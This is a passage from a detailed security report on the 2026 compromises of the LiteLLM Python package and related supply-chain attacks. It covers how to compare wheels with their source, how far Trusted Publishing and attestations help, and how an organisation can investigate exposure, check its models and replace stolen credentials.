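SafeDep's comparison relied on Git, the version-control system GitHub uses. Git stores a hash of the contents of every file in every commit. Singh calculated the same kind of hash for each file in LiteLLM's source distribution and looked for it in the project's public history.

All but five files matched a public commit from 08:50 UTC that morning. Four of the five, all named `Cargo.toml`, had gained a harmless line about a readme file. The fifth was `pyproject.toml`, which contains the package's build instructions. It had gained the line `data = "cook"`, which makes the build tool maturin copy a folder called `cook` into the wheel. No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained that line or that folder.

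The release didn't match its tag either. LiteLLM's tag `v1.107.0` pointed to an earlier commit, from 06:59, in which the project's version number was 1.108.0.

These differences aren't equally suspicious. The genuine 1.106.2 release had the same edits to its `Cargo.toml` files, so a tool that flagged every mismatch would have flagged that release too. Untidy tagging can also be innocent. The `cook` folder is much more suspicious, because it adds code that runs at start-up and isn't in the public source.

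The choice of release file also matters. The source distribution didn't include the `cook` folder, so someone who compared only that archive would have found just one odd line. The wheels, which most people install, listed all three malicious files in `RECORD`, their table of contents.

A team can make a basic comparison of its own before adopting a release:

1. On a clean machine, download the wheel without installing it. Pip's `download` command does this, and the option `--only-binary :all:` stops it from building a source distribution.
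2. Unzip the wheel and list its contents. Look first for `.pth` files, `sitecustomize.py` and `usercustomize.py`.
3. Compare the remaining Python files with the tagged commit on GitHub.
4. Compare them with the previous release too, to separate new differences from those that the project's build always produces.

The second step takes a minute and would have exposed both LiteLLM 1.82.8 and 1.107.0. It would also flag some legitimate packages, including `setuptools`, which installs its own `.pth` file. The LiteLLM 1.82.7 malware was inside an existing file, so finding it required the third step.

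#### Where comparison stops working

Most of a `torch` wheel consists of compiled libraries, which have no direct counterpart in the repository. An attacker could hide malware in one of them without changing the Python files, so comparing those files with the repository would not detect it.

A reproducible build would cover compiled code but is much harder to arrange. Two builds of the same source can differ because of timestamps, file order, folder names or compiler versions. If a wheel contains copied system libraries, as `igraph`'s does, a rebuild needs the same versions of those libraries. A rebuild of `torch` also needs the same GPU toolkit. A failed match is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless earlier releases of the package could be rebuilt exactly.

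Both methods also depend on the public source being clean. The October attacker could have added the `cook` folder to LiteLLM's public repository. The package would then have matched its source, although anyone watching the repository could have seen the new files. The attacker instead kept the code in a separate repository, which created the mismatch that SafeDep found.

### The checks against both LiteLLM attacks

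The March releases were easier to recognise as irregular. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* cites Endor Labs' finding that the releases contained code that was not on GitHub, and FutureSearch found no tag or GitHub release for either version. The table shows the result of each check for both attacks. "Alarm" includes cases where the check would have blocked the upload.

| Check | Alarm in March (1.82.7 and 1.82.8)? | Alarm in October (1.107.0)? |
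|---|---|---|
| Download matches PyPI's hash | no | no |
| Signature on the container image | not relevant: the official image was clean | no: the pipeline signed the bad image |
| Trusted Publishing | probably, if LiteLLM had used it and revoked its old tokens | no: the registered pipeline made the upload |
| Attestation from the usual workflow | yes, if earlier releases had carried one | no: any attestation would have been genuine |
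| Tag on GitHub | yes: no tag existed | only if someone compared the tag with the package |
| Wheel compared with public source | yes | yes |
| Independent rebuild from public source | yes, if LiteLLM's builds are reproducible | yes, on the same condition |

Only the checks on content would have worked both times. The others work only if the right people control the release process, and in October they didn't. A one-day waiting period set in pip would have kept 1.107.0 out of Python environments without anyone examining the release, but it has no effect on someone who starts the `latest` container image.

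Outsiders couldn't see the clearest warning in October, which was that somebody had used the owner's account to switch off the restrictions on the release repository. If LiteLLM had received an alert about that change and acted on it, it could have stopped the release before anyone downloaded it.

### Would Trusted Publishing have prevented the March attack?

The day after the March attack, FutureSearch wrote that Trusted Publishing "would have prevented this" because the attackers would have had to compromise the GitHub workflow, not just a PyPI token. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing within a week, and in October an attacker compromised the workflow.

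This weakens FutureSearch's headline more than its reasoning. With Trusted Publishing, there would have been no long-lived token for the March attackers to steal. But the compromised Trivy scanner ran in the same environment as the release steps, so if that environment had been allowed to request upload tokens from PyPI, the scanner could have requested one itself. LiteLLM also separated its scans from its releases after March, which closes that route. The two changes together would probably have stopped the March attack, but it is less clear that Trusted Publishing alone would have.

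The Ultralytics attacker had already got past Trusted Publishing in 2024, first through the project's own workflow and then with a leftover token.

The October attack on LiteLLM shows that a project using Trusted Publishing has to guard its GitHub accounts as carefully as it once guarded its PyPI token. LiteLLM had left an unrestricted owner's token inside an experimental tool. The attack doesn't show that Trusted Publishing is useless. The attacker needed control of a GitHub organisation, which most thieves of a PyPI token don't have, and spent 11 days inside LiteLLM's systems before publishing anything. One failure also can't show how many attacks the method has prevented, because a prevented upload leaves no release to count.

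FutureSearch also recommended attestations, which it described as a cryptographic chain from the source commit to the published file. LiteLLM's workflow ran in the release repository but fetched the package's code from another, which would have left a gap in that chain. An ordinary PyPI attestation would have correctly identified the release repository without revealing that the code came from the attacker's repository. Full SLSA provenance might have exposed the switch if it had listed the repository that supplied the code and someone had checked it.

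Attestations can still help against a stolen token. Brett Cannon, a Python core developer, describes one way in *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* (snarky.ca). Python's standard lock file can store a package's attestation data, so if a project normally publishes with attestations and a new version arrives without one, a developer who updates the lock file can see that something has changed. This would have helped in March only if LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations. In October the publisher's identity would not have changed.

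Before October, some Python developers already doubted whether anyone can really trust the green checkmark that PyPI displays, a question raised in the abstract of a July EuroPython talk, *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026). The checkmark is reliable evidence of where an upload came from, but reading it as a safety rating would have been a mistake on 21 October.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

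During the October attack, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. It then began revoking every token connected to its internal systems and suppliers. In *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had built, signed and published the malware, and that its hardening after March had not prevented this.

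LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. On 15 November, with version 1.111.0-dev.3, it began signing its images through the identity of the release workflow instead of with a stored key. PyPI's attestations use the same method, which leaves no signing key for an attacker to copy.

The new keyless signatures protect against a stolen key, but they would not necessarily have exposed the October release, because the attacker controlled LiteLLM's release repository. The instructions for a 4 December version, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes*, tell users to check that the signature came from a particular workflow file on that repository's main branch. If the attacker had made the malicious change on that branch and kept the workflow file's name, the signature would have passed this check.

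LiteLLM has also opened a private registry that gives customers fixes for severe vulnerabilities before the public gets them, and Trail of Bits has reviewed its code. Those measures address flaws in the software, but whether the next release is genuine still depends on who can change the release repository, which outsiders cannot easily check.

### How many packages carry attestations

Attestations have spread quickly since PyPI introduced them in November 2024, but most uploads still lacked one in 2025.

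| Measure | November 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with Trusted Publishing | more than 19,000 | more than 50,000 |
| Share of the year's uploads made through it | not published | more than 20% |
| Share of the year's uploads with an attestation | not published | 17% |
| Attestations in total | more than 20,000 | not published |
| Share of the 360 most-downloaded packages with attestations | just over 5% | not published |

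The 2024 figures come from Trail of Bits and Sigstore, and the 2025 figures from PyPI's annual review (2025). Developers published more than 3.9 million new files on PyPI in 2025, so 17% would be about 660,000 files with attestations.

That can't be converted into a number of packages, because a package with compiled code may upload dozens of wheels for each release, one for each combination of platform and Python version, while a simple package uploads two files. A project needs Trusted Publishing before it can publish attestations, so the 50,000 projects that use it give a rough upper limit, which would be about 8% of the 616,266 packages that Mahon and colleagues examined. The share is probably higher among heavily used packages, because the standard GitHub publishing action has added attestations by default since 29 October 2024, as Willison noted in *PyPI now supports digital attestations*.

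Trail of Bits runs *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, a tracker for the 360 most-downloaded packages. It marks a package green if its latest release has attestations and yellow if the project could publish them but hasn't. Packages that have published nothing since the feature began are in a separate category, because PyPI doesn't add attestations to old files. A package can therefore be green while an older version on a company's servers has no attestation.

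#### PyTorch packages

PyPI doesn't break its figures down by field, so they don't show how common attestations are in the PyTorch ecosystem. They also leave out copies of `torch` that come from elsewhere. Ultralytics already had signed publishing records in 2024. The six packages from Lightning's makers that Costa found still using long-lived tokens couldn't have had attestations for releases published with those tokens. These few examples from the incidents can't represent everything built on PyTorch.

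An operator can get the attestation for a specific file from PyPI's Integrity API by supplying the package name, version and file name. Companies that install packages from an internal server can keep the attestations too. The documentation for Pulp, a program for running such servers, explains how to copy attestations from PyPI along with the packages and verify them with `sigstore` or `pypi-attestations`.

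For each package, the operator should note which repository and workflow normally publish it. A change in either, or a missing attestation on a package that usually has one, is a good reason to hold back an update and compare the wheel with its source. Most packages on PyPI have still never had an attestation, and for those a missing one is no reason for suspicion.

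## Investigating one pipeline: whether it took in a compromised component

Checking a release helps only teams that haven't installed it yet. A team that may already have installed a malicious version has to work out what its own machines did, and many of the records it needs disappear within days or months.

A hypothetical company trains and serves models. Its CI service builds a training image every day at 11:30 UTC and runs about twenty test jobs a day on runners, which are temporary machines deleted after each job. Researchers work in notebooks on long-lived machines. A Kubernetes cluster serves the finished models from an image that engineers built in February. Nobody at the company chose LiteLLM, but a library for evaluating models requires it and accepts any version. On 3 April 2026, after reading about another company's breach, the security team starts checking whether the company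 had installed any of the malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March.

### Why a clean scan isn't enough

In this example, the team scans every image and machine and finds neither malicious version, although the malware had run on two of the company's machines.

One was the runner that built the training image on 24 March. Pip installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, the build started Python for a quick test, and the job ran out of memory and failed. The next day's build worked, so nobody investigated the failure. The compromised image never reached the company's registry, and the CI service deleted the runner.

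The other was a notebook machine, which installed 1.82.8 at 13:25 and froze. The researcher restarted it and created a new Python environment the next morning. That removed the package but not a program that the malware had placed in the researcher's home folder.

In *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), Datadog tells defenders to assume that any machine that installed a bad version exposed all its credentials, rather than only check whether the package is present. It also warns that reverting to a safe version doesn't complete the clean-up.

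### The odds before anyone opens a log

A team can estimate its risk from the number of builds it runs. A build that starts at a random time of day has a 46/1,440 chance, or about 3%, of starting in a 46-minute window. The chance that at least one of *n* independent builds starts in that window is 1 − (1 − 46/1,440)^*n*, or about 48% for twenty builds.

The 46 minutes come from FutureSearch's early account of the LiteLLM attack. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is more reliable and gives much higher odds.

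| Unpinned builds on the day | 46-minute window | 2 h 32 min window |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random time | 3% | 11% |
| Twenty, at independent random times | 48% | 89% |
| Twenty, at independent random times between 08:00 and 18:00 UTC | 80% | 99.7% |
| Twenty that all start together, at a random time | 3% | 11% |

The third row best fits a team in Europe, where people start most builds during working hours. In the last row, a single code change starts twenty jobs at once, so together they are no more likely than one job to run during the window. The table assumes that every build would accept the newest version.

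Once a team knows when its builds ran, it no longer needs to estimate the odds that one ran during an exposure window. The company's training build starts at 11:30, which is five minutes after the short window closed but well inside the PyPI window.

The odds are still useful when records are missing. Suppose a team ran twenty builds at random times and can show that fifteen were clean, but has no records of the other five. The chance that at least one of those five fell in PyPI's window is 1 − (1 − 152/1,440)^5, or 43%. The same calculation for all twenty builds gives 89%, so checking three-quarters of them only halved the risk.

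### Eight places to look

The investigation starts with records of what the company's tools chose and downloaded, and ends with a search for signs that somebody has used the company's credentials. The lifetimes below are defaults or typical values, and many companies change them.

| Record | What a match shows | What can hide an infection | How long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-file history | A resolver chose the bad version | Builds that ignore the lock file | As long as the Git history |
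| Build logs | A job downloaded or installed it | Quiet mode, or deleted logs | 90 days by default on GitHub |
| Package-proxy logs | A particular machine fetched it | Machines that contact PyPI directly | As long as the company chooses |
| Installer caches | The machine downloaded it | Caching switched off, or a purge | Until someone clears the cache or deletes the machine |
| Image layers | The image contained it | An image that the registry has deleted | Until the registry deletes the image |
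| Files on disk | The malware probably ran | Malware that stole data and left no file | Until removal; temporary files often go at a restart |
| Outbound network records | A machine contacted the attackers' servers | Machines outside the company's network | As long as the company chooses, often weeks |
| Use of credentials | Somebody used a stolen credential | A thief who hasn't used it yet | 90 days in AWS's default event history |

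#### Lock-file history

The team has to search past versions of the lock file as well as the current one. The command `git log --all -S"1.82.8" -- uv.lock` lists every commit that added or removed that text. Some matches may belong to another package with the same version number.

A real match in a lock file shows that a resolver picked the malicious release on some machine, often a developer's laptop. That machine may not have installed the release, because a tool can usually write a lock file from package metadata alone. But the machine needs checking even if nobody merged the lock file change.

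Finding no match in the lock file is good evidence only for builds that install from it. The invented company installs only its serving image from the lock file, so the result clears that image but not the training image or the tests.

#### Build logs

Pip normally prints a line such as "Successfully installed litellm-1.82.8", which is close to proof of installation. The company finds that line in the log of the failed training build. A "Downloading" line alone is weaker evidence, because pip may have fetched the file and then stopped before installing it.

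After the March attack, LiteLLM published two user-contributed scripts that search the logs of every job in a GitHub or GitLab organisation. Both can miss infections because their search window ends too early in the day. They also search the current day's jobs by default, so anyone who ran them on 25 March without editing the date searched the wrong day.

The scripts' search pattern also allows only one character between the package name and the version. It matches pip's `litellm-1.82.8` but not `litellm==1.82.8`, the form uv prints when it installs a package. In the first 46 minutes of the attack, uv made 27% of the downloads of 1.82.8. The scripts also treat a job as clean if its log has been deleted, so an investigator should count missing logs separately from clean ones.

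Even a complete log may not list the installed versions. Two of the company's test jobs started during the exposure window and ran pip in quiet mode, which hides the installation messages. Both jobs finished normally. Because 1.82.8 tended to start processes until a machine froze, this is evidence that neither job installed a compromised version, but only weak evidence.

A daily Docker build may not run pip every day, because Docker can reuse a stored layer if the install command hasn't changed. A build on 24 March that reused an older layer installed nothing new, but a layer created that day could have gone into images built for days afterwards. The team should therefore check when Docker created the layer as well as when the build ran.

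GitHub keeps build logs for 90 days by default, so logs from the day of the attack expired on 22 June. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the lists of exposed organisations came out on 11 and 12 August. An organisation that first learned of its exposure from those lists could no longer check its GitHub build logs unless it had saved them or extended the retention period.

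#### Package-proxy logs

A package proxy, the internal server from which many companies install packages, can log which machine fetched a file and when. The company's proxy log shows that the notebook machine fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 13:25, fourteen minutes after PyPI had quarantined the package, because the proxy still had its own copy. Investigators therefore need to search the log up to the time someone removed the file from the proxy.

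A negative result from the proxy log covers only machines that must use the proxy. The company's CI runners belong to an outside provider and contact PyPI directly, so the log can't show whether the two quiet jobs downloaded a compromised component.

Stored copies may also help explain why thefts continued after the quarantine. SOCRadar's last record of stolen data dates from 20:09 UTC on 24 March, about nine hours after the quarantine by its own timing and seven by PyPI's. SOCRadar attributes the later thefts to malware still running on infected machines, but new installs from proxies and caches would produce the same pattern.

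#### Installer caches

The FutureSearch engineer found the malicious LiteLLM file in his laptop's cache of downloaded packages. A match there shows that somebody downloaded the file on that machine, but not which environment received it.

An empty cache proves little, because engineers often switch caching off in image builds to save space. A runner's cache normally disappears with the runner. Some CI services save the cache and restore it for the next job, which can preserve the evidence but can also reinstall the malware.

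Following security advice can destroy this evidence. In 2022, PyTorch told people affected by torchtriton to uninstall it and run `pip3 cache purge`. Purging the cache prevents pip from reinstalling the same copy, but an investigator should first save a list of the cached files with their dates and hashes.

#### Image layers

If a Docker build installs LiteLLM 1.82.8 in one step and uninstalls it in the next, the package won't appear in the finished container, but the image layer from the first step still contains it. An investigator can export the image with `docker save` and search each layer for a folder named `litellm-1.82.8.dist-info`.

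Registries often delete old images automatically to save space, so the image from the day of the attack may already be gone. The company's failed build never produced a stored image, so searching the registry would have found nothing even on 24 March.

In its advisory on the malicious `mistralai` 2.4.6, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), Mistral AI counts users as affected if they installed that version during the exposure window or if it is present in a lock file, build artifact, container image or package cache. The company also tells users to check private mirrors and base images.

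#### Files on disk

Datadog lists several files that the LiteLLM malware could leave behind. Uninstalling the package normally removes its `.pth` file, but not the `sysmon.py` script in the user's `.config` folder or the service that restarts it. That script regularly contacted the attackers' server, downloaded a program to `/tmp/pglog` and ran it. The company finds `sysmon.py` in the researcher's home folder.

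According to Datadog, the malware sends the stolen data before it installs `sysmon.py`, so finding the script suggests that the data has already been sent. Not finding it is less informative, because the malware may have sent the data and then crashed before installing the script.

The search command in LiteLLM's notice is also too narrow. It looks for the `.pth` file in one system folder for Python 3.13, so it misses virtual environments, other Python versions and uv's cache. `find / -name litellm_init.pth` searches the whole disk and avoids starting Python, since starting Python could trigger the malware.

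Other attacks leave different files. According to Mistral AI, `mistralai` 2.4.6 ran only on Linux and downloaded a program to `/tmp/transformers.pyz`, a name similar to that of the transformers library. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that the self-spreading malware behind that attack could also persist in developer tools such as VS Code and Claude Code. A search limited to Python folders would miss it there.

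#### Outbound network records

A machine has to look up a domain's address before it can send data there, so DNS logs are a good place to search for the attackers' domains. A match strongly suggests that the malware ran, although a security researcher or an automatic scanner may have looked up the domain instead. Traffic logs can show how much data was sent, but not which credentials the LiteLLM malware took, because it encrypted the data it stole.

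The company finds a lookup from the notebook machine. It finds nothing for the training build because the runner was on the CI provider's network, and the company never had that network's lookup records.

The stolen data may also have gone to an address that looks harmless. CloudSEK reports that when the malware in the March campaign couldn't reach its server, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there. Datadog documents this behaviour in the Trivy and Checkmarx stages. Investigators can look for this by searching their GitHub accounts for repositories named `tpcp-docs` or `docs-tpcp`, and the audit log for deleted ones.

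#### Use of credentials

Cloud providers and Kubernetes can log who requested a secret. Datadog suggests searching AWS and Kubernetes logs for secrets requested by `Python-urllib`, Python's built-in web client, which most companies' normal tools don't use to request secrets. In Kubernetes, which runs containers in groups called pods, Datadog also recommends looking for pods whose names start with `node-setup-`.

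At 13:31 on 24 March, one such request used the notebook's access token to list the serving cluster's secrets. This exposed every password and key stored in the cluster, even though the cluster had never installed LiteLLM and its image dated from February.

Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that, after the October attack on LiteLLM, thieves were trying stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. They were checking which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. A team that runs models through Amazon should therefore look for unfamiliar requests to its model services as well as for new servers.

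Attackers can also wait before using stolen credentials. SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of compressed data from the March campaign, and a buyer might use a key months after the theft. A log with no suspicious activity shows only that nobody has yet used the credential in a way that the log records. Some records are also kept only briefly. For example, GitHub's audit log keeps records of repository copying for just seven days.

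### How sure the company can be

CloudSEK recommends three labels for the organisations in its data. "Exposed" means the organisation has a link to an affected package, "probable compromise" means there is evidence that the code ran or reached credentials, and "confirmed compromise" means somebody has verified malicious activity. The labels also work for the machines in a single company.

The notebook machine and the serving cluster are confirmed cases. The training runner is a probable case, because its log shows version 1.82.8 being installed, a Python test starting and the machine running out of memory. The two test jobs that showed no symptoms count as exposed, and the surviving records probably can't show whether the malware ran in them. Datadog advises against assuming that a system is safe without proof that the malware never ran.

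An investigation can also confidently rule out a compromise. A build that installs only from a lock file with hashes, dated before the attack, would have rejected the malicious files. Similarly, LiteLLM ruled out exposure to the `mistralai` attack because it neither installs nor imports that package. Both facts show that the malware had no way in, which is much stronger evidence than finding no traces of it afterwards.

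### What affected organisations disclosed

#### Mercor

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, publicly linked its breach to LiteLLM about a week after the March attack. Hartman (2026) described this in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* as the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected.

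Nobody had published data to support that number at the time, and SOCRadar's later analysis doesn't clearly support it either. Of the 2,188 organisations in that analysis, 103 first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM attack. But the data comes from CI systems, so it could miss companies whose laptops or servers were infected.

The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan reported a claim of up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, and mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in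 an incident database.

Mercor (2026) published its conclusions on 25 June, 93 days after the attack. It wrote that the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, had a very limited impact on customer information, and had not affected employee data. It began notifying the affected experts the same day. It also reported that all the leading AI laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months.

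In the statement, Mercor says it discovered the activity quickly but doesn't say how. It also doesn't give the number of affected experts or mention the four terabytes that Lapsus$ claimed. The three months show how long it can take to work out whose data was lost, even with help from Google's Mandiant and other investigators.

#### OpenAI and Mistral AI

The attacks that the AI laboratories disclosed in spring 2026 began with JavaScript packages. In the first, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a library for web requests. SecurityWeek quotes OpenAI as confirming that the job had access to the signing certificate, which Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI.

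OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI based this conclusion partly on when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job. Other teams can make the same comparison if their logs record the time of each step, but a malicious process that keeps running in the background could still read a secret that enters the job later.

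The other attack hit TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, on 11 May. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from code repositories that those employees could read. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun moving to safer settings that would have blocked the download, but it had not yet updated these two devices.

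Mistral AI traced its part in the TanStack attack to one developer's device. Attackers published malicious versions of its client libraries, but the JavaScript versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file. Mistral AI reported no impact on its global infrastructure and closed the investigation within two days of publishing its advisory. GajShield, a security vendor, reports that Mistral also confirmed the compromise of a code management system, but not of its hosted services, user data or research environments. Someone who read only the advisory might not have realised that source code was at risk.

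| Organisation | Attack | Time to first public statement | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | LiteLLM, 24 March | about a week | Sensitive data of some experts, and limited customer information |
| OpenAI | Axios, 31 March | 10 days | Certificate exposed but probably not stolen |
| Mistral AI | TanStack, 11 May | about a day | Malicious client libraries, and a compromised code-management system |
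| OpenAI | TanStack, 11 May | 2 days | Credentials stolen from code repositories |

These times are measured to the companies' public statements, and the companies may have known earlier. They also come only from organisations that noticed a problem and either chose to announce it or had to. Others may still not know they were affected. InfoStealers, which analysed the data stolen in March, found working secrets that it couldn't link to any organisation, so it couldn't warn the owners.

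The largest documented theft in the campaign came through Trivy. SOCRadar cites CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, which concluded with high confidence that attackers used Trivy to enter a European Commission cloud account. The attackers took about 91.7 GB of compressed data.

### Could the malware have altered data, checkpoints or weights?

Malware on a training machine can usually do whatever the training job can, and the job has to read data and write checkpoints, the saved copies of a partly trained model. An attacker could therefore change a model as well as steal keys. The attacks on AI packages have mainly led to credential theft, and neither Datadog's analysis of the LiteLLM malware nor Mistral AI's advisory describes any change to datasets or weights.

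Some attackers did destroy files. NewMaxx (2026) reports in *mistralai PyPI 2.4.6 Compromise* that the malware in that package could delete files on machines in certain places. Datadog found that a script from an earlier stage of the March campaign wiped Kubernetes machines whose settings suggested they were in Iran. Deleted data is a serious loss, but a team would notice it much sooner than a subtle change to a model.

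Reading the malicious package can't rule out such a change, because the LiteLLM malware could download and run further programs, and the attackers could have sent different ones to different machines. If `/tmp/pglog` still exists on a machine, it may show what that machine received. On most machines, a restart or the deletion of the container will have removed it.

A team that wants to check its models has to consider several kinds of tampering, and each needs different records.

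| What the attacker could do | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Edit stored data or an existing checkpoint | Hashes made before the attack and kept where the training machine can't change them |
| Change a training job while it runs | The last checkpoint from before the attack, the order of the training data, and detailed training logs |
| Use stolen cloud credentials to replace files later | Old versions of the files, and a log of who wrote them |
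| Hide code in a checkpoint | The checkpoint itself, which the team can inspect without running its code |

The first kind of tampering is the easiest to check. The invented company's notebook machine could write to the shared data folder, so the team compares each file with a list of hashes from 20 March. The team then needs to explain only the files that have changed since that date. The list would be much less useful if the same machine could have rewritten it.

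Hashes can't reveal that an attacker tampered with a training job while it was running. If the malware altered training examples in memory, the job would save a corrupted model and record a correct hash of it. The team could retrain from a checkpoint saved before the attack, using the same data, and compare the results. But training on graphics processors often gives slightly different results each time, so a small difference wouldn't prove tampering. Ordinary quality tests could also miss a change that affects only rare inputs.

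Cloud storage needs checking for longer than the training machine does, because stolen credentials keep working after the machine has been cleaned. Amazon's standard activity log doesn't record reads and writes of individual stored files unless the customer turns that logging on. A team that hadn't turned it on before the attack may be able to recover old versions of a file but not find out who replaced it.

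Checkpoints can also carry malware to another machine. PyTorch's traditional file format can contain Python code that runs when somebody loads the file. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has blocked this by default, but older versions and programs that switch off the protection remain at risk. Loading a suspicious checkpoint is therefore a bad way to test it.

After the TanStack attack, OpenAI checked its published software for unauthorised changes and reviewed records of what had been signed with its old certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence of altered software. Software is easier to check than a model's weights because a company can compare it with the source code, whereas weights have no readable source, only a record of how the company trained them.

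Retraining is a reasonable precaution when the malware ran on the training machines and the model will have an important use. Repeating 48 hours of training on 512 graphics processors would cost about $49,000, assuming a price of $2 per processor-hour. That may be a lot to spend to guard against a kind of tampering that nobody has observed in these attacks, especially if the hashes and logs look normal. For a small model that takes an hour to train, retraining may be cheaper than investigating.

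### Replacing every credential

CloudSEK advises organisations to replace valuable credentials without waiting for proof of theft. This is sensible because copying a password leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may see no sign of theft until somebody uses the copy. The malware could also read much more than LiteLLM's own keys. SOCRadar found login tokens from 1,001 organisations and AWS keys from 321, compared with OpenAI keys from 157.

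#### What it costs

Replacing credentials takes staff time and can break systems that still use the old ones. OpenAI revoked user sessions and temporarily restricted the release of new code. Users of its Mac applications also had to update them twice, by 8 May after the Axios compromise (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026) and by 12 June after the TanStack attack.

A rough calculation can show when replacement is worth the cost. Suppose replacing everything would cost a team $40,000 and a theft would cost it $1 million. Replacement pays for itself if the chance of theft is above 4%. For one build at a random time, PyPI's window and the midpoint of its estimate for unpinned installs give a chance of 4.8% (10.6% × 45%). The 46-minute window gives 1.4%. In this example, using the wrong window length would reverse the decision.

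The calculation is too pessimistic in counting every infection as a costly theft, because attackers may never use some of what they take. It also leaves out harm to other people. A stolen token for publishing packages may cost its owner little but expose thousands of users, so a team should replace it even when its own expected loss is small.

A team can replace only some of its credentials, and Datadog recommends starting with those that can publish code, control CI systems, read shared secrets or create new cloud machines. The invented company should replace every credential that the notebook, the serving cluster and the training runner could reach. It can also work out which secrets the two quiet test jobs received, and if there were only a few, replacing them would take less time than investigating further.

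#### The order matters

Revoking a token can set off malware that is still running. The JavaScript malware in the TanStack campaign could leave behind a program called `gh-token-monitor`. Borecraft (2026), a small technical site, warns that this program is ready to wipe the machine's files, and tells users to stop and delete the program before they revoke any GitHub tokens.

Replacing credentials on an infected machine can also expose the new ones to the attacker. It is safer to disconnect the machine, copy the evidence, remove or rebuild the infected system, and then create new credentials from a clean machine. Disconnecting comes first because the old credentials keep working during the clean-up. If the team can't finish quickly, it can block the most dangerous old credentials from another machine after checking for programs like `gh-token-monitor`.

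Replacing credentials incompletely can leave attackers with access. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March after an earlier theft, but not all at once. According to SOCRadar, Aqua acknowledged that the attacker may have seen the new tokens. Less than three weeks later, attackers used the remaining access to compromise Trivy, and through it LiteLLM. LiteLLM then made a similar mistake with the master key that led to its October attack. Both companies knew about the exposure and had begun to deal with it. A team should therefore test that each old credential no longer works before it ends its investigation.
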